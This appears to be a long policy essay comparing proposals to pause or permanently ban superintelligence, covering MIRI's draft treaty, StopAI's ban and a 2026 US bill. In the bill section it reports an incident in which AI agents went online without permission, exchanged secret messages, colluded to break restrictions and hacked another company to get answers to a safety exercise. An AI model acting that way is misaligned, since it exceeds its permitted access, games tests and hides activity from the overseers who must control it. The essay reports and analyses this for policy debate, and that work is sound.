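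Soares had given a different argument for it in MIRI's 2024 strategy announcement. He thought regulators would find it hard to recognise when advanced AI had become safe to build, whereas human enhancement and brain emulation carry lower risks and it is easier to see whether they have worked. Easier verification matters for any ban with a lifting condition, but it solves only part of the problem. A government could test whether people had become more intelligent, but to lift the ban it would have to trust a few exceptional people, instead of a machine, when they said alignment was solved.

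Some readers of the announcement doubted that such people would be safe. One pointed out that even the kindest person, if uploaded and upgraded to superintelligence, might destroy everybody by accident during what would feel to them like millions of years. Another suggested enhancing many people with different values, slowly enough that none of them got far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much smaller increase in intelligence, just large enough for people to design an aligned AI. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and would guard against it by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

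Others objected to the timing. A supporter of the new strategy guessed that breeding much smarter people by repeatedly selecting embryos would take a century or two, and thought mind uploading was many decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They don't offer enhancement as an alternative to a halt, because enhanced researchers would still need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. They also tell readers who dislike enhancement that the two sides can still "shake hands" on shutting down frontier AI development, and argue later about whether to ban or subsidise enhancement.

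### Why never would be a loss

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares wants the halt to last forever. In the 2024 announcement, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and referred readers to an essay in which Soares argued that an amazing future requires it. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon said that almost all the great improvements in human welfare had come from applying intelligence to problems, and that a superintelligence people could steer would continue this on a much larger scale.

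In the same interview he described what a good superintelligence would do, using Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. The system would try to work out what people would want if they had more time to think and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then lead them to that future and stop anyone else from spoiling it. Bourgon hadn't heard of another plan for a good world with superintelligence. This is very far from ControlAI's hope that AI will remain a tool. On this question MIRI is closer to the AI companies, whose goal it shares, though it rejects their methods and haste.

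Truthdig's hostile review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, complains that the book tells the public too little about this. The book says humanity "could still decide not to build it", and the review argues that readers would naturally conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares never want superintelligence. It contrasts this with a 2024 MIRI report, which says that never building such systems "would be tragic". The complaint is fair about that sentence, but Yudkowsky and Soares are open about the goal of eventually building superintelligence on the book's website, where they discuss how enhanced researchers might build one that is "truly aligned and stable".

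### How the halt would end under the draft treaty

Scher and three colleagues on the governance team drafted the treaty, which they call an agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. (An earlier version on the book's website was called a treaty, and one of the drafters said the new name was mostly rhetorical.) In the preamble, the countries agree to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions may change.

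The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would try to. A perfectly obedient system with that ability would therefore be illegal, as it would be under ControlAI's British bill. Countries would also ban some kinds of research, and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit that PauseAI and StopAI propose. Military action against a country that broke the rules remains possible, as in Yudkowsky's essay, but only as a last resort.

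Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions, while leaving the details open:

- alignment researchers have a record, over some years, of solving the problems they set out to solve;
- experts have settled on methods that work for superintelligence;
- there are strong controls against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single project under worldwide monitoring does the building, with due caution.

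Leaders could add others, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. Like FLI, the drafters want something close to a scientific consensus, but they don't ask for public support as FLI does.

These conditions appear in the drafters' explanation of the treaty but not in its articles on duration and revision, which have no test for ending the halt. The treaty has "unlimited duration", and only an Executive Council can amend it. At first the council has two members, the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so the prohibition would end when both governments agreed to end it. They could do so with none of the suggested conditions met. If either refused, the halt would continue even if scientists agreed it was safe to proceed.

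Other countries would have little say. They could recommend amendments, which the council would not have to adopt, and attend a conference every three years to review how the treaty was working. The council could admit more members only if the United States and China both agreed. PauseAI's 2026 proposal would instead let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system. Scher and colleagues argue that their arrangement is realistic and that requiring consensus makes it harder for short-term pressure to weaken the rules. They answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing the treaty with the present course, which they say would leave perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence.

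A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in danger. Leaving would not restore its right to build advanced AI. During the year it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or disable them permanently, and afterwards the remaining members could still act against it if it tried to develop superintelligence. Development could therefore lawfully resume only if the two leading powers decided on it together. One reader of the draft asked which superpower would sign away so much. A drafter replied that leaders would sign only if they already feared superintelligence, and that countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. He also admitted he had little confidence in the exact terms, because the team has no particular expertise in them.

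Scher and colleagues write that the halt could "potentially" last decades. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want a treaty that can hold for a long time but that leaders can end early if the problem turns out to be easy. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but say it might not be enough. They expect that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want at least some years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

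In an appendix they sketch a possible history of the treaty in six stages. In the fifth, the world uses the time to solve the problems that stand in the way of the sixth, the "safe implementation of superintelligence". They present this as an illustration, not a recommendation, but it shows that they intend the treaty to be temporary.

Human enhancement is absent from their argument for a long halt, their suggested conditions for ending it and the six stages. It is also absent from MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the treaty, which covers all fifteen articles. There MIRI says the extra time is for better coordination between countries, stronger infrastructure and research into the safe design of superhuman minds. The treaty would not hinder enhancement, though. It allows AI for medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, which could include the biological research that Yudkowsky once thought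 of exempting.

Leaving enhancement out makes political sense. Scher and colleagues point out that governments might support a halt because they fear unemployment or war, even if they don't worry about misaligned AI. A clause about genetically altered scientists would give those governments a reason not to join, and they could stop large training runs without accepting it.

### The complaint that there is no exit plan

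After MIRI published the draft, other AI safety researchers criticised it online. The most serious objection came from an advocate of a rival proposal called Plan A, or controlled takeoff. Under Plan A, governments would also take control of the AI race, but they would then let AI advance slowly and use the strongest systems they could still control to do safety research. If that failed, they would fall back on making humans smarter.

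This critic agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it definitely would, and thought Scher and colleagues blurred the two claims. He objected more strongly to the restrictions on AI research. Besides time, he argued, alignment researchers need money, talent, computing power and, above all, more capable AI, both to assist them and to experiment on. A treaty that restricts these slows the work that is supposed to end the halt, and he said one could reasonably describe this as having no good exit plan. He had also taken part in simulations of such a regime, with people playing the governments, and it often broke down.

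A defender of the treaty, who had not helped draft it, answered that it does have an exit, because it creates a body that can change the rules once developers make a convincing case that their system is safe. The defender thought that specifying the test today would be pretence, and that better-informed people could decide later. The critic replied that once the body began approving AI development, the world would be following Plan A anyway. Another commenter thought safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for an exception.

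One drafter said the treaty was the last or second-to-last step before AI progress resumed, which confirms that the halt is meant to end but doesn't explain how. The drafter also told a more sympathetic reader that the team didn't have good answers about the details of the research restrictions and might spend a couple of months on them. How much the treaty would slow safety research depends on those details, so the critic's main objection is unresolved.

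Scher and colleagues had given their reasons for rejecting the AI-assisted route in the paper itself. They argue that an early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment, while a stronger one is more likely to be misaligned and dangerous. It may also refuse to help, or help badly, and people would have trouble knowing which. The critic thought it plausible, though not certain, that people could safely get useful work out of AI somewhat above human level, at least in some fields. Whether they could is partly an empirical question. (How anyone could check the safety of such a system belongs to the wider question of whether a developer can ever demonstrate safety.)

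The defender was right that a treaty can create a body to lift restrictions without telling it in advance what evidence to accept. But the treaty's suggested conditions include a record of success in alignment research, and the treaty would keep researchers from using the most capable systems to build that record. If those systems are important for learning alignment, the halt could prolong itself. This matters little to Yudkowsky, because he doesn't think ordinary researchers would solve alignment with such systems anyway, and he places his hope in enhanced humans instead. Without that hope, the treaty depends on research that it would slow down. The drafters left enhancement out, which makes the treaty easier to sign but weakens their answer to this criticism.

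### How long, in the view of MIRI's own people

MIRI's leaders also differ about how long a halt could last. In 2023, Yudkowsky estimated that safety alone would take at least thirty years, and Barnett and Scher allowed for centuries. In May 2026, Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that the agreement was not "the type of thing that works for 50 years" and called it a stopgap of "something like 10 or 20 years". He argued that training keeps getting more efficient, and that far more efficient machines must be possible because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Someone with a few good ideas, he said, might eventually build a powerful AI on a handful of desktop computers. He didn't want to prevent superintelligence forever, and he thought it would be impossible.

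Bourgon's figure is for how long governments could enforce a halt, while Yudkowsky's is for how long the problem requires, so both could be right. In that case the halt would collapse before anyone had solved alignment. A twenty-year halt would also be too short for the enhancement plan if the most practical method involved embryos, because the first enhanced people would barely be adults by the end of it and would still need years or decades for their research. The plan has enough time only if biologists find a way to enhance adults, or if governments maintain the halt for much longer than Bourgon expects.

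Bourgon explained to Clearer Thinking how a ban could work without a police state, using the genetic engineering of human embryos as an example. He said tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, but scientists agreed that it was too risky and too close to tampering with what it means to be human, and anyone who does it loses their funding and colleagues. He hopes for a similar taboo on building superintelligence. But the taboo on engineering embryos also discourages one of the more obvious ways to make people smarter, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who write of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", would presumably want scientists to relax it.

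## StopAI: a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence

StopAI wants governments to permanently ban AGI, not just superintelligence. It is the only one of the five groups that openly wants a ban with no condition for lifting it. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, would call it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

### What governments would shut down

StopAI asks governments to close every project that builds general-purpose AI models, destroy the models that already exist and forbid anyone to make more. It counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, because a model like that can learn tasks nobody programmed it to do. StopAI thinks such a model could in principle take over AI research and improve itself into a superintelligence. The ban would eliminate most of today's chatbots. PauseAI would stop companies from training many new models, but it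 says almost all existing AI could stay.

Governments would also disband any company that exists only to build general-purpose AI, and close other companies' general-purpose AI divisions. They would track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons.

StopAI also proposes bans that have little to do with extinction. Members of a profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video would become illegal, and governments would destroy whatever already exists, because of deepfakes, scams and copying from artists. Yet StopAI says it doesn't necessarily want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive," and a ban on all AI-generated pictures goes further than that.

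StopAI wants a new US federal agency to protect Americans from AI. Its members could not profit from AI and would have to be expert enough to understand new developments without a company explaining them. Above all, they would have to believe that nobody can ever solve the control problem, which is how to control the behavior of an AGI or superintelligence. StopAI fears that anyone who thought otherwise would fail to enforce a permanent ban.

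StopAI would require its experts to believe that AGI can never be made safe. This requirement does more than the word "permanent" to stop the ban from ending. Parliaments can repeal permanent laws, but they usually ask experts first, and an expert convinced by a proof that AGI could be safe would no longer qualify for the job. PauseAI also allows that alignment may be unsolvable, but it wants researchers to find out.

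### The limit of 10¹² operations

StopAI would begin by destroying every neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Because developers keep finding methods that need less compute, it would then lower the limit to 10¹² FLOP, ten trillion times less. It expects this to still allow some single-purpose AI tools.

StopAI compares the lower limit with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPS, or 80 trillion operations a second. The limit, however, is on the total number of operations in training, and Watson would have reached it in an eightieth of a second. A chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of the speed of the data-centre chip in the earlier example, would reach it in a hundredth of a second.

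Rough arithmetic shows what would be left. Training a network on one example takes about three times as many operations as running it once.

| Training run | Total operations | Compared with the 10¹² limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student's exercise: 100,000 weights learn to read handwritten digits from 60,000 images, shown ten times | about 4 × 10¹¹ | under half of it |
| ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, on 1.3 million photos shown ninety times | about 3 × 10¹⁸ | three million times over |
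| StopAI's first limit, roughly GPT-4 | 10²⁵ | ten trillion times over |

Training ResNet-50 would reach the limit after about forty photos. Software that looks for tumours in scans often uses networks of this kind, so the limit would end nearly all useful training of neural networks, including training for the single-purpose tools StopAI says it wants to spare.

StopAI may have confused operations per second with total operations. If it meant the number of operations a machine running at 10¹² operations a second can do in a year, the limit would be about 3 × 10¹⁹. ResNet-50 would fall below that limit and GPT-4 far above it, which is closer to what StopAI says it wants. But StopAI does expect severe disruption. It suggests phasing out the forbidden systems slowly "to prevent infrastructure collapse", then says a fast phase-out would be better because collapse is better than extinction.

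### From "no proof" to "never"

The main argument for the ban is that no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one.

No experiment can show this, because an experiment lasts a limited time and covers a limited number of situations. The same is true of tests of everything else people make. No trial can show that a vaccine will never harm anyone sixty years later, and no load test can show that a bridge will stand forever. This limit isn't a good enough reason not to build something, because it would rule out bridges too.

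StopAI argued in a July 2025 press release that AGI is different because extinction is "irrecoverable", so developers must prove "absolute safety" before they build anything that might cause it. Miotti and Yudkowsky also argue that nobody gets a second try, and this does justify a much higher standard for AGI than for bridges.

But it doesn't justify an infinitely high one. Research on dangerous viruses might carry some tiny chance of ending humanity, but few people would ban all of it for that reason alone. The size of the chance matters, so StopAI needs to show that an AGI is fairly likely to go wrong at some point in its existence.

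"Forever" makes disaster close to certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. Suppose an AGI has a 1 per cent chance of turning on humanity every year. Humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent but falls by a tenth each year as people (or the AGI itself) fix problems, the chance of surviving forever is about 90 per cent. Most people would refuse a 10 per cent chance of extinction too, but that argument depends on the figures.

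StopAI also moves too quickly from the limits of experiments to the limits of proof. Mathematicians know that the angles of any flat triangle add up to 180 degrees without having measured every triangle. A mathematical guarantee of the kind Meindertsma hopes for could, in principle, also cover cases that no experiment reaches, though whether researchers could produce one for an advanced AI is a separate and largely technical question. To justify a permanent ban, StopAI needs a reason to think that no such guarantee can exist and that the yearly risk can't be permanently reduced.

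### Ellen's case that control must fail

Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to StopAI, argues in *The Control Problem* that no method can safely contain the effects of "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning AI that runs its own mines, factories and power supply and no longer needs people. He credits the technical argument to Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist.

Such a system would have an enormous number of software and hardware parts, which would keep changing as it learns, repairs itself and grows. When a change happens to help the altered parts last longer or spread, those parts become more common, even if neither people nor the AI planned it. Ellen compares this with feathers, which began as hair-like growths on small dinosaurs that had no plan to fly.

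Machines also do well in conditions that kill people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and electronics last longer with little oxygen or water. Ellen argues that, over time, the parts that spread will be those that push the planet towards such conditions. He calls this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the AI's physical material. It doesn't matter if the AI begins with kind goals, because this selection acts on every physical effect its parts have, including those that the AI and its makers don't monitor.

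*Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping a learning machine safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine. Inventors tried for centuries to feed a machine's lost energy back into it, but friction always stopped the machine. An engineer trying to keep a learning machine safe would have to correct every harmful change for as long as it runs. The essay also quotes a friend who complains that researchers speak of aligning AGI as a single task, when they would have to align its successors too. That is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose plan depends on getting the first superintelligence right.

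In a long, mostly friendly comment on *The Control Problem*, one reader called the ecological argument valuable but thought it described a plausible future, not a logically necessary one. The reader argued that machines could move to other planets, and that a more intelligent species can restrain itself for many generations, as Hindus in India have by refusing to eat cows. The reader added that a superhuman AI might be so good at keeping to its values that nobody should expect a failure even on geological timescales.

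Ellen replied that expecting the machines to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some might go, but those that stayed would be enough to destroy us. He dismissed the cow example because his argument is about self-sufficient machines, not human societies. That is too quick, since the reader was attacking the general idea that selection always beats restraint. He gave a better answer earlier in the exchange, arguing that children who harm the people around them usually suffer for it, and human evolution has favoured those who don't harm others, whereas self-sufficient machines would lose nothing if people died.

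The comparison with perpetual motion is weak because perpetual motion would break the conservation of energy, a law that has survived every test, while there is no established law that control must fail. Phones and hard disks already use error-correcting codes, which can make copying errors as rare as engineers like if they store enough extra data. An AI could probably protect its own goals from random change in the same way for a very long time. This doesn't refute Ellen's argument, because the same goals could have new effects in a changed world, but he needs a proof, which the analogy doesn't provide.

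In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen outlines a possible proof that long-term AGI safety is a contradiction. Researchers would establish theoretical limits on controlling any AGI, then show that some process that ends in unsafe conditions lies outside those limits. He describes this as a research field whose purpose is to check the premises and the reasoning, so it would be premature to treat the conclusion as established. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that control is possible, points out that nobody has rigorously shown the control problem to be solvable either.

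Some readers object that nobody can be completely certain that something is impossible. Ellen calls this a nitpick, because people shouldn't risk humanity on the hope that a basic law of physics is wrong. I think he would be right if he had established such a law, but for now the doubt is the more ordinary one of whether his argument works.

When the reader said that the arguments showed at most that control is unsolvable in practice, Ellen answered that this would be enough reason to do everything possible "now" to restrict AI companies. She is right that it would be, but practical obstacles can go away, so they support the kind of ban that PauseAI and MIRI want, which people should revisit if that happens. The permanent ban that StopAI wants needs the stronger claim that control is impossible in principle.

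Ellen's argument also applies only to AI that can survive without people, which GPT-4 could not do because, for example, it can't mine copper. The process he describes would also take hundreds of years. To connect the argument to current models, StopAI argues that a general-purpose model could quickly lead, through recursive self-improvement, to a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. If that is wrong, people would have some time between building an AGI and losing the ability to stop it, and a failure in that time would not necessarily be total.

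StopAI also has a reason for a permanent ban that doesn't depend on the safety argument. "We believe human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence," it writes in the proposal. This is a value, like Kirchner's wish that people should go on doing science, and no theorem about safety could satisfy or refute it. Someone who holds it can consistently support a permanent ban even if they think Ellen is wrong. StopAI puts most of its effort into the safety argument, perhaps because more people fear death than share this value.

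### How certain is the extinction?

In its July 2025 press release, StopAI headlined a protest with the words "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The slogan implies that death is certain unless AI is stopped, but the figures StopAI cites are lower. It quotes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers as putting the chance that AGI causes human extinction at 19 per cent, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as "kind of fifty fifty" on whether we survive. Either figure would still be an excellent reason to stop.

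Ellen's argument, if sound, would make extinction nearly certain eventually, but over centuries. StopAI's urgency comes from forecasts, some of which have aged badly. It suggested that OpenAI's o3 model was "potentially AGI", but companies have since released much stronger models without causing human extinction. StopAI's defence is that expecting AGI too early is much safer than expecting it too late. If campaigners act as though AGI is a year away and it takes five, that is fine, but acting as though it is five years away when it is one could be fatal. This is sensible advice about when to act, but it has no bearing on how long a ban should last.

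Claims that AGI will certainly kill everyone may also harm the people who believe them. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Kirchner said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". After Kirchner disappeared, Ellen, whose own theory is very bleak, asked activists to stop saying that AGI may kill us all by 2027. PauseAI avoids some of this harm by not asking supporters to agree on how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

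### Blockades and the break with Kirchner

StopAI's plan for winning the ban relies on a study by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which found that peaceful movements very often succeed once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part, or about 12 million people in the United States. StopAI would start there, because the leading companies are American, and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. In its proposal, StopAI says it is still trying to make contacts in both countries and asks for help. It also says activists should be prepared to die.

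On 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain. Transformer reported three arrests, including Reichstadter's.

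StopAI was also hostile to researchers who try to make AI safe. That month one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, many of whom fund or work on AI safety, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. In April another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio. This hostility makes some sense if safety is impossible, because safety researchers would then be helping companies pretend otherwise.

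The group softened its message in the autumn of 2025, when it elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as its leader. Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting in November. He came back to ask for access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but StopAI expelled him.

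Accounts of the threat that followed differ. Goldman reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Members of StopAI told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat, and StopAI's public statement mentioned only the victim's fear that Kirchner might get a weapon. No attack took place. Kirchner missed a court date, his bicycle and camping gear were gone from his house, and he was still missing in July 2026. Friends said that he had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister.

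StopAI described its aim in that statement as a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". Under the group's own definitions, such a ban would leave AGI legal. This was probably loose wording in an emergency, since the group has continued to call for a ban on both.

### Who runs it in 2026, and what it asks for

StopAI has five co-leaders, one of whom, Valerie Sizemore, also handles the press. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protests, have been mentoring them on how to look after each other. Reichstadter's position is unclear. Morgan says he left in August 2025 after internal disputes, while StopAI says it removed him. But Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) described him as affiliated with the group and reported that he spoke at its press conference.

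That press conference was for the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the lead organisers, over the February 2025 blockade. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime if the person committed it to prevent a greater harm. The defence had also tried to make Sam Altman testify. Someone from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena on stage in November 2025, but a court quashed it in December.

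Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn, even though StopAI wants a permanent ban and he has said that FLI's prohibition isn't a ban in the usual sense. The jury convicted her on all four counts, but the judge dismissed one on free speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, to 14 days in jail, reduced to seven with credit for good time. She must also stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although Reichstadter had been in San Francisco's county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

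StopAI still demands a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence. It now takes that demand to San Francisco's City Hall as well as to the companies because, as Kaufmyn said at a press conference after her sentencing, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". City supervisors can't ban AGI in other states or countries. About 20 people came to that press conference, and about 20 to the one before the trial.

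The group says it "exercises the will of the people", and cites a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. The pollster didn't ask how long regulators should prevent it. When FLI's pollster offered "never" as a separate answer two years later, fewer than a third of respondents chose it, even for superhuman AI.

Kaufmyn's reasons differ slightly from the proposal's. She told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from "corporations running the world", and that she wants ordinary people to stand up to billionaires who build dangerous technology "when we are telling them not to". She objects here to building AI without consent. The proposal would forbid even a safe, publicly owned AGI that the public had voted for, but it is less clear that Kaufmyn would.

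## The 2026 US bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new government department has written rules for it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

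The sponsors were reacting partly to an incident at OpenAI in July. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they say that more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet without permission, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find them.

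### What the ban covers

The sponsors described superintelligence differently from one text to the next.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, 3 September | AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments |
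| Sanders on X, 3 September | "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control" |
| Bill text, 23 September, as Stan reports it | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks; or AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| FLI's Statement, 2025 | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |

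*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, sets the lowest threshold for a ban, since it covers even a system that only matches people. FLI defines such a system as AGI and would let companies build it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's ban covered Astra, and the new department would have had to supervise its destruction.

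By 23 September, the bill no longer seemed to include the words "match or". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text as covering AI that beats human performance, and the Associated Press also reported that the system must exceed human ability. This wording is closer to FLI's definition but probably still broader, because FLI compares the AI with all humans. "Human performance" could mean an ordinary adult's performance, and an AI can beat ordinary adults at most mental tasks long before it beats every specialist. If courts took it to mean the best human performance, the two definitions would be nearly the same.

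An earlier bill, which Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, also covered AI that matches human abilities. It has one cosponsor from each party, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

### Warning signs and penalties

Casar also highlighted a ban on AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. ControlAI's British draft has a similar list but bans such abilities only when the AI uses them without meaningful human control.

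If the capacity to deceive is enough, this part of the bill could cover ordinary chatbots, which can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Their press release supports this objection. In it, the sponsors complain of agents that acted in secret, and Casar says current models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly.

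It is less clear whether the bill would outlaw those models for good. According to the September summary, the department would monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Stan also reports that the bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If a company can remove the ability and keep the model, the rule on precursors is more like a product recall than the ban on nerve gas.

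People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

### How the pause would end

The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, the same threshold that PauseAI and StopAI use. It would start at once and, according to Stan, last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is "fully staffed" and has written its rules. From then on, companies could build or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar stressed that the pause would not cover all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

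The condition for lifting the pause is therefore administrative. PauseAI would allow large training runs again only with a guarantee of safety. Under the bill, they could resume once the department had hired its staff, published its rules and approved the companies' plans, even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment. The rules are supposed to ensure safe development, so a strict department might refuse every plan, but a lenient one could approve them all within months.

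"Fully staffed" is an odd condition for ending the pause, because government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave some posts empty. Congress could also prolong it, perhaps without meaning to, by refusing to fund the department.

Sanders had earlier proposed a pause that was harder to end. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate, after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the clause under which the halt lasts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI safety law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Only a vote by elected politicians could therefore have ended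 the March moratorium, whereas a department can end the pause in the September bill by finishing its preparations.

### How permanent the ban is

The department would enforce the ban on superintelligence but could not end it, and no charter would allow a company to build a superintelligence. The ban would be permanent in the sense that it has no expiry date, but a later Congress could repeal it, normally with a majority in both houses and the president's signature. ControlAI's British bill would be permanent in the same sense.

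Sanders, a sponsor of the bill, said he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and his fellow sponsor Casar spoke of AI "too powerful to control". Taken literally, these phrases would exempt a superintelligence that people could fully control. But the bill's definition, as Stan reports it, depends on what a system can do, so a perfectly obedient machine that could overthrow a government would still be illegal. A company that had solved alignment could not use this as a defence in court, and could only ask Congress to repeal the law as no longer needed.

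The sponsors wrote a lifting condition for the pause, so they probably left one out of the ban deliberately. Still, nothing in their announcement resembles StopAI's view that human thought should always stay at the forefront of intelligence, which would be a reason to keep the ban even if superintelligence were safe. Their case is mostly about danger and loss of control, and they also demand that the American people and the rest of the world decide the future instead of a few technology companies. If researchers removed the danger and voters consented, most of that case would disappear.

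Some supporters don't expect a ban to last forever. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thought a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that people shouldn't be playing such games. His view that it could go extremely right gives him a reason to want it one day.

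The bill also makes it a goal of American foreign policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue the agreements. A treaty could make the ban more durable, because repealing the American law would not by itself release the United States from the treaty. But Congress cannot make China sign, and the domestic ban and pause would begin without waiting for China.

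### How the bill fits the five groups' positions

Roll Call's report on the unveiling quotes none of the five groups and mentions no objection from them to the word "permanent" or to the pause. This is only weak evidence that they were silent, since campaigners often respond on social media or in emails to their members. Their proposals better indicate what each group would like and dislike in the bill.

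The bill is closest to what ControlAI wants. Like ControlAI's draft law for Britain, it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to defeat a government, lists precursor skills and has no procedure for ending the ban. StopAI would get the permanence it asks for, but companies could still build AGI under the narrower September definition. Once the pause ended, they could also resume training the large models that StopAI wants governments to destroy.

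FLI gave Sanders a platform at its Pro-Human Assembly eight days before the bill appeared. The charters resemble the licences that Anthony Aguirre called for at about the same time. But the ban includes neither of the conditions in FLI's 2025 Statement.

PauseAI and MIRI have more reason to dislike the word "permanent", since neither wants the halt to last forever if people can solve the problems. But MIRI's draft treaty lets governments end the halt, so MIRI might accept a law that Congress can repeal. PauseAI might object more to the bill stopping American companies before seeking a treaty. PauseAI's leaders had ruled out a unilateral pause earlier in the year, though Fournes had softened on this by late September.

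### The Alliance for Secure AI and ITIF

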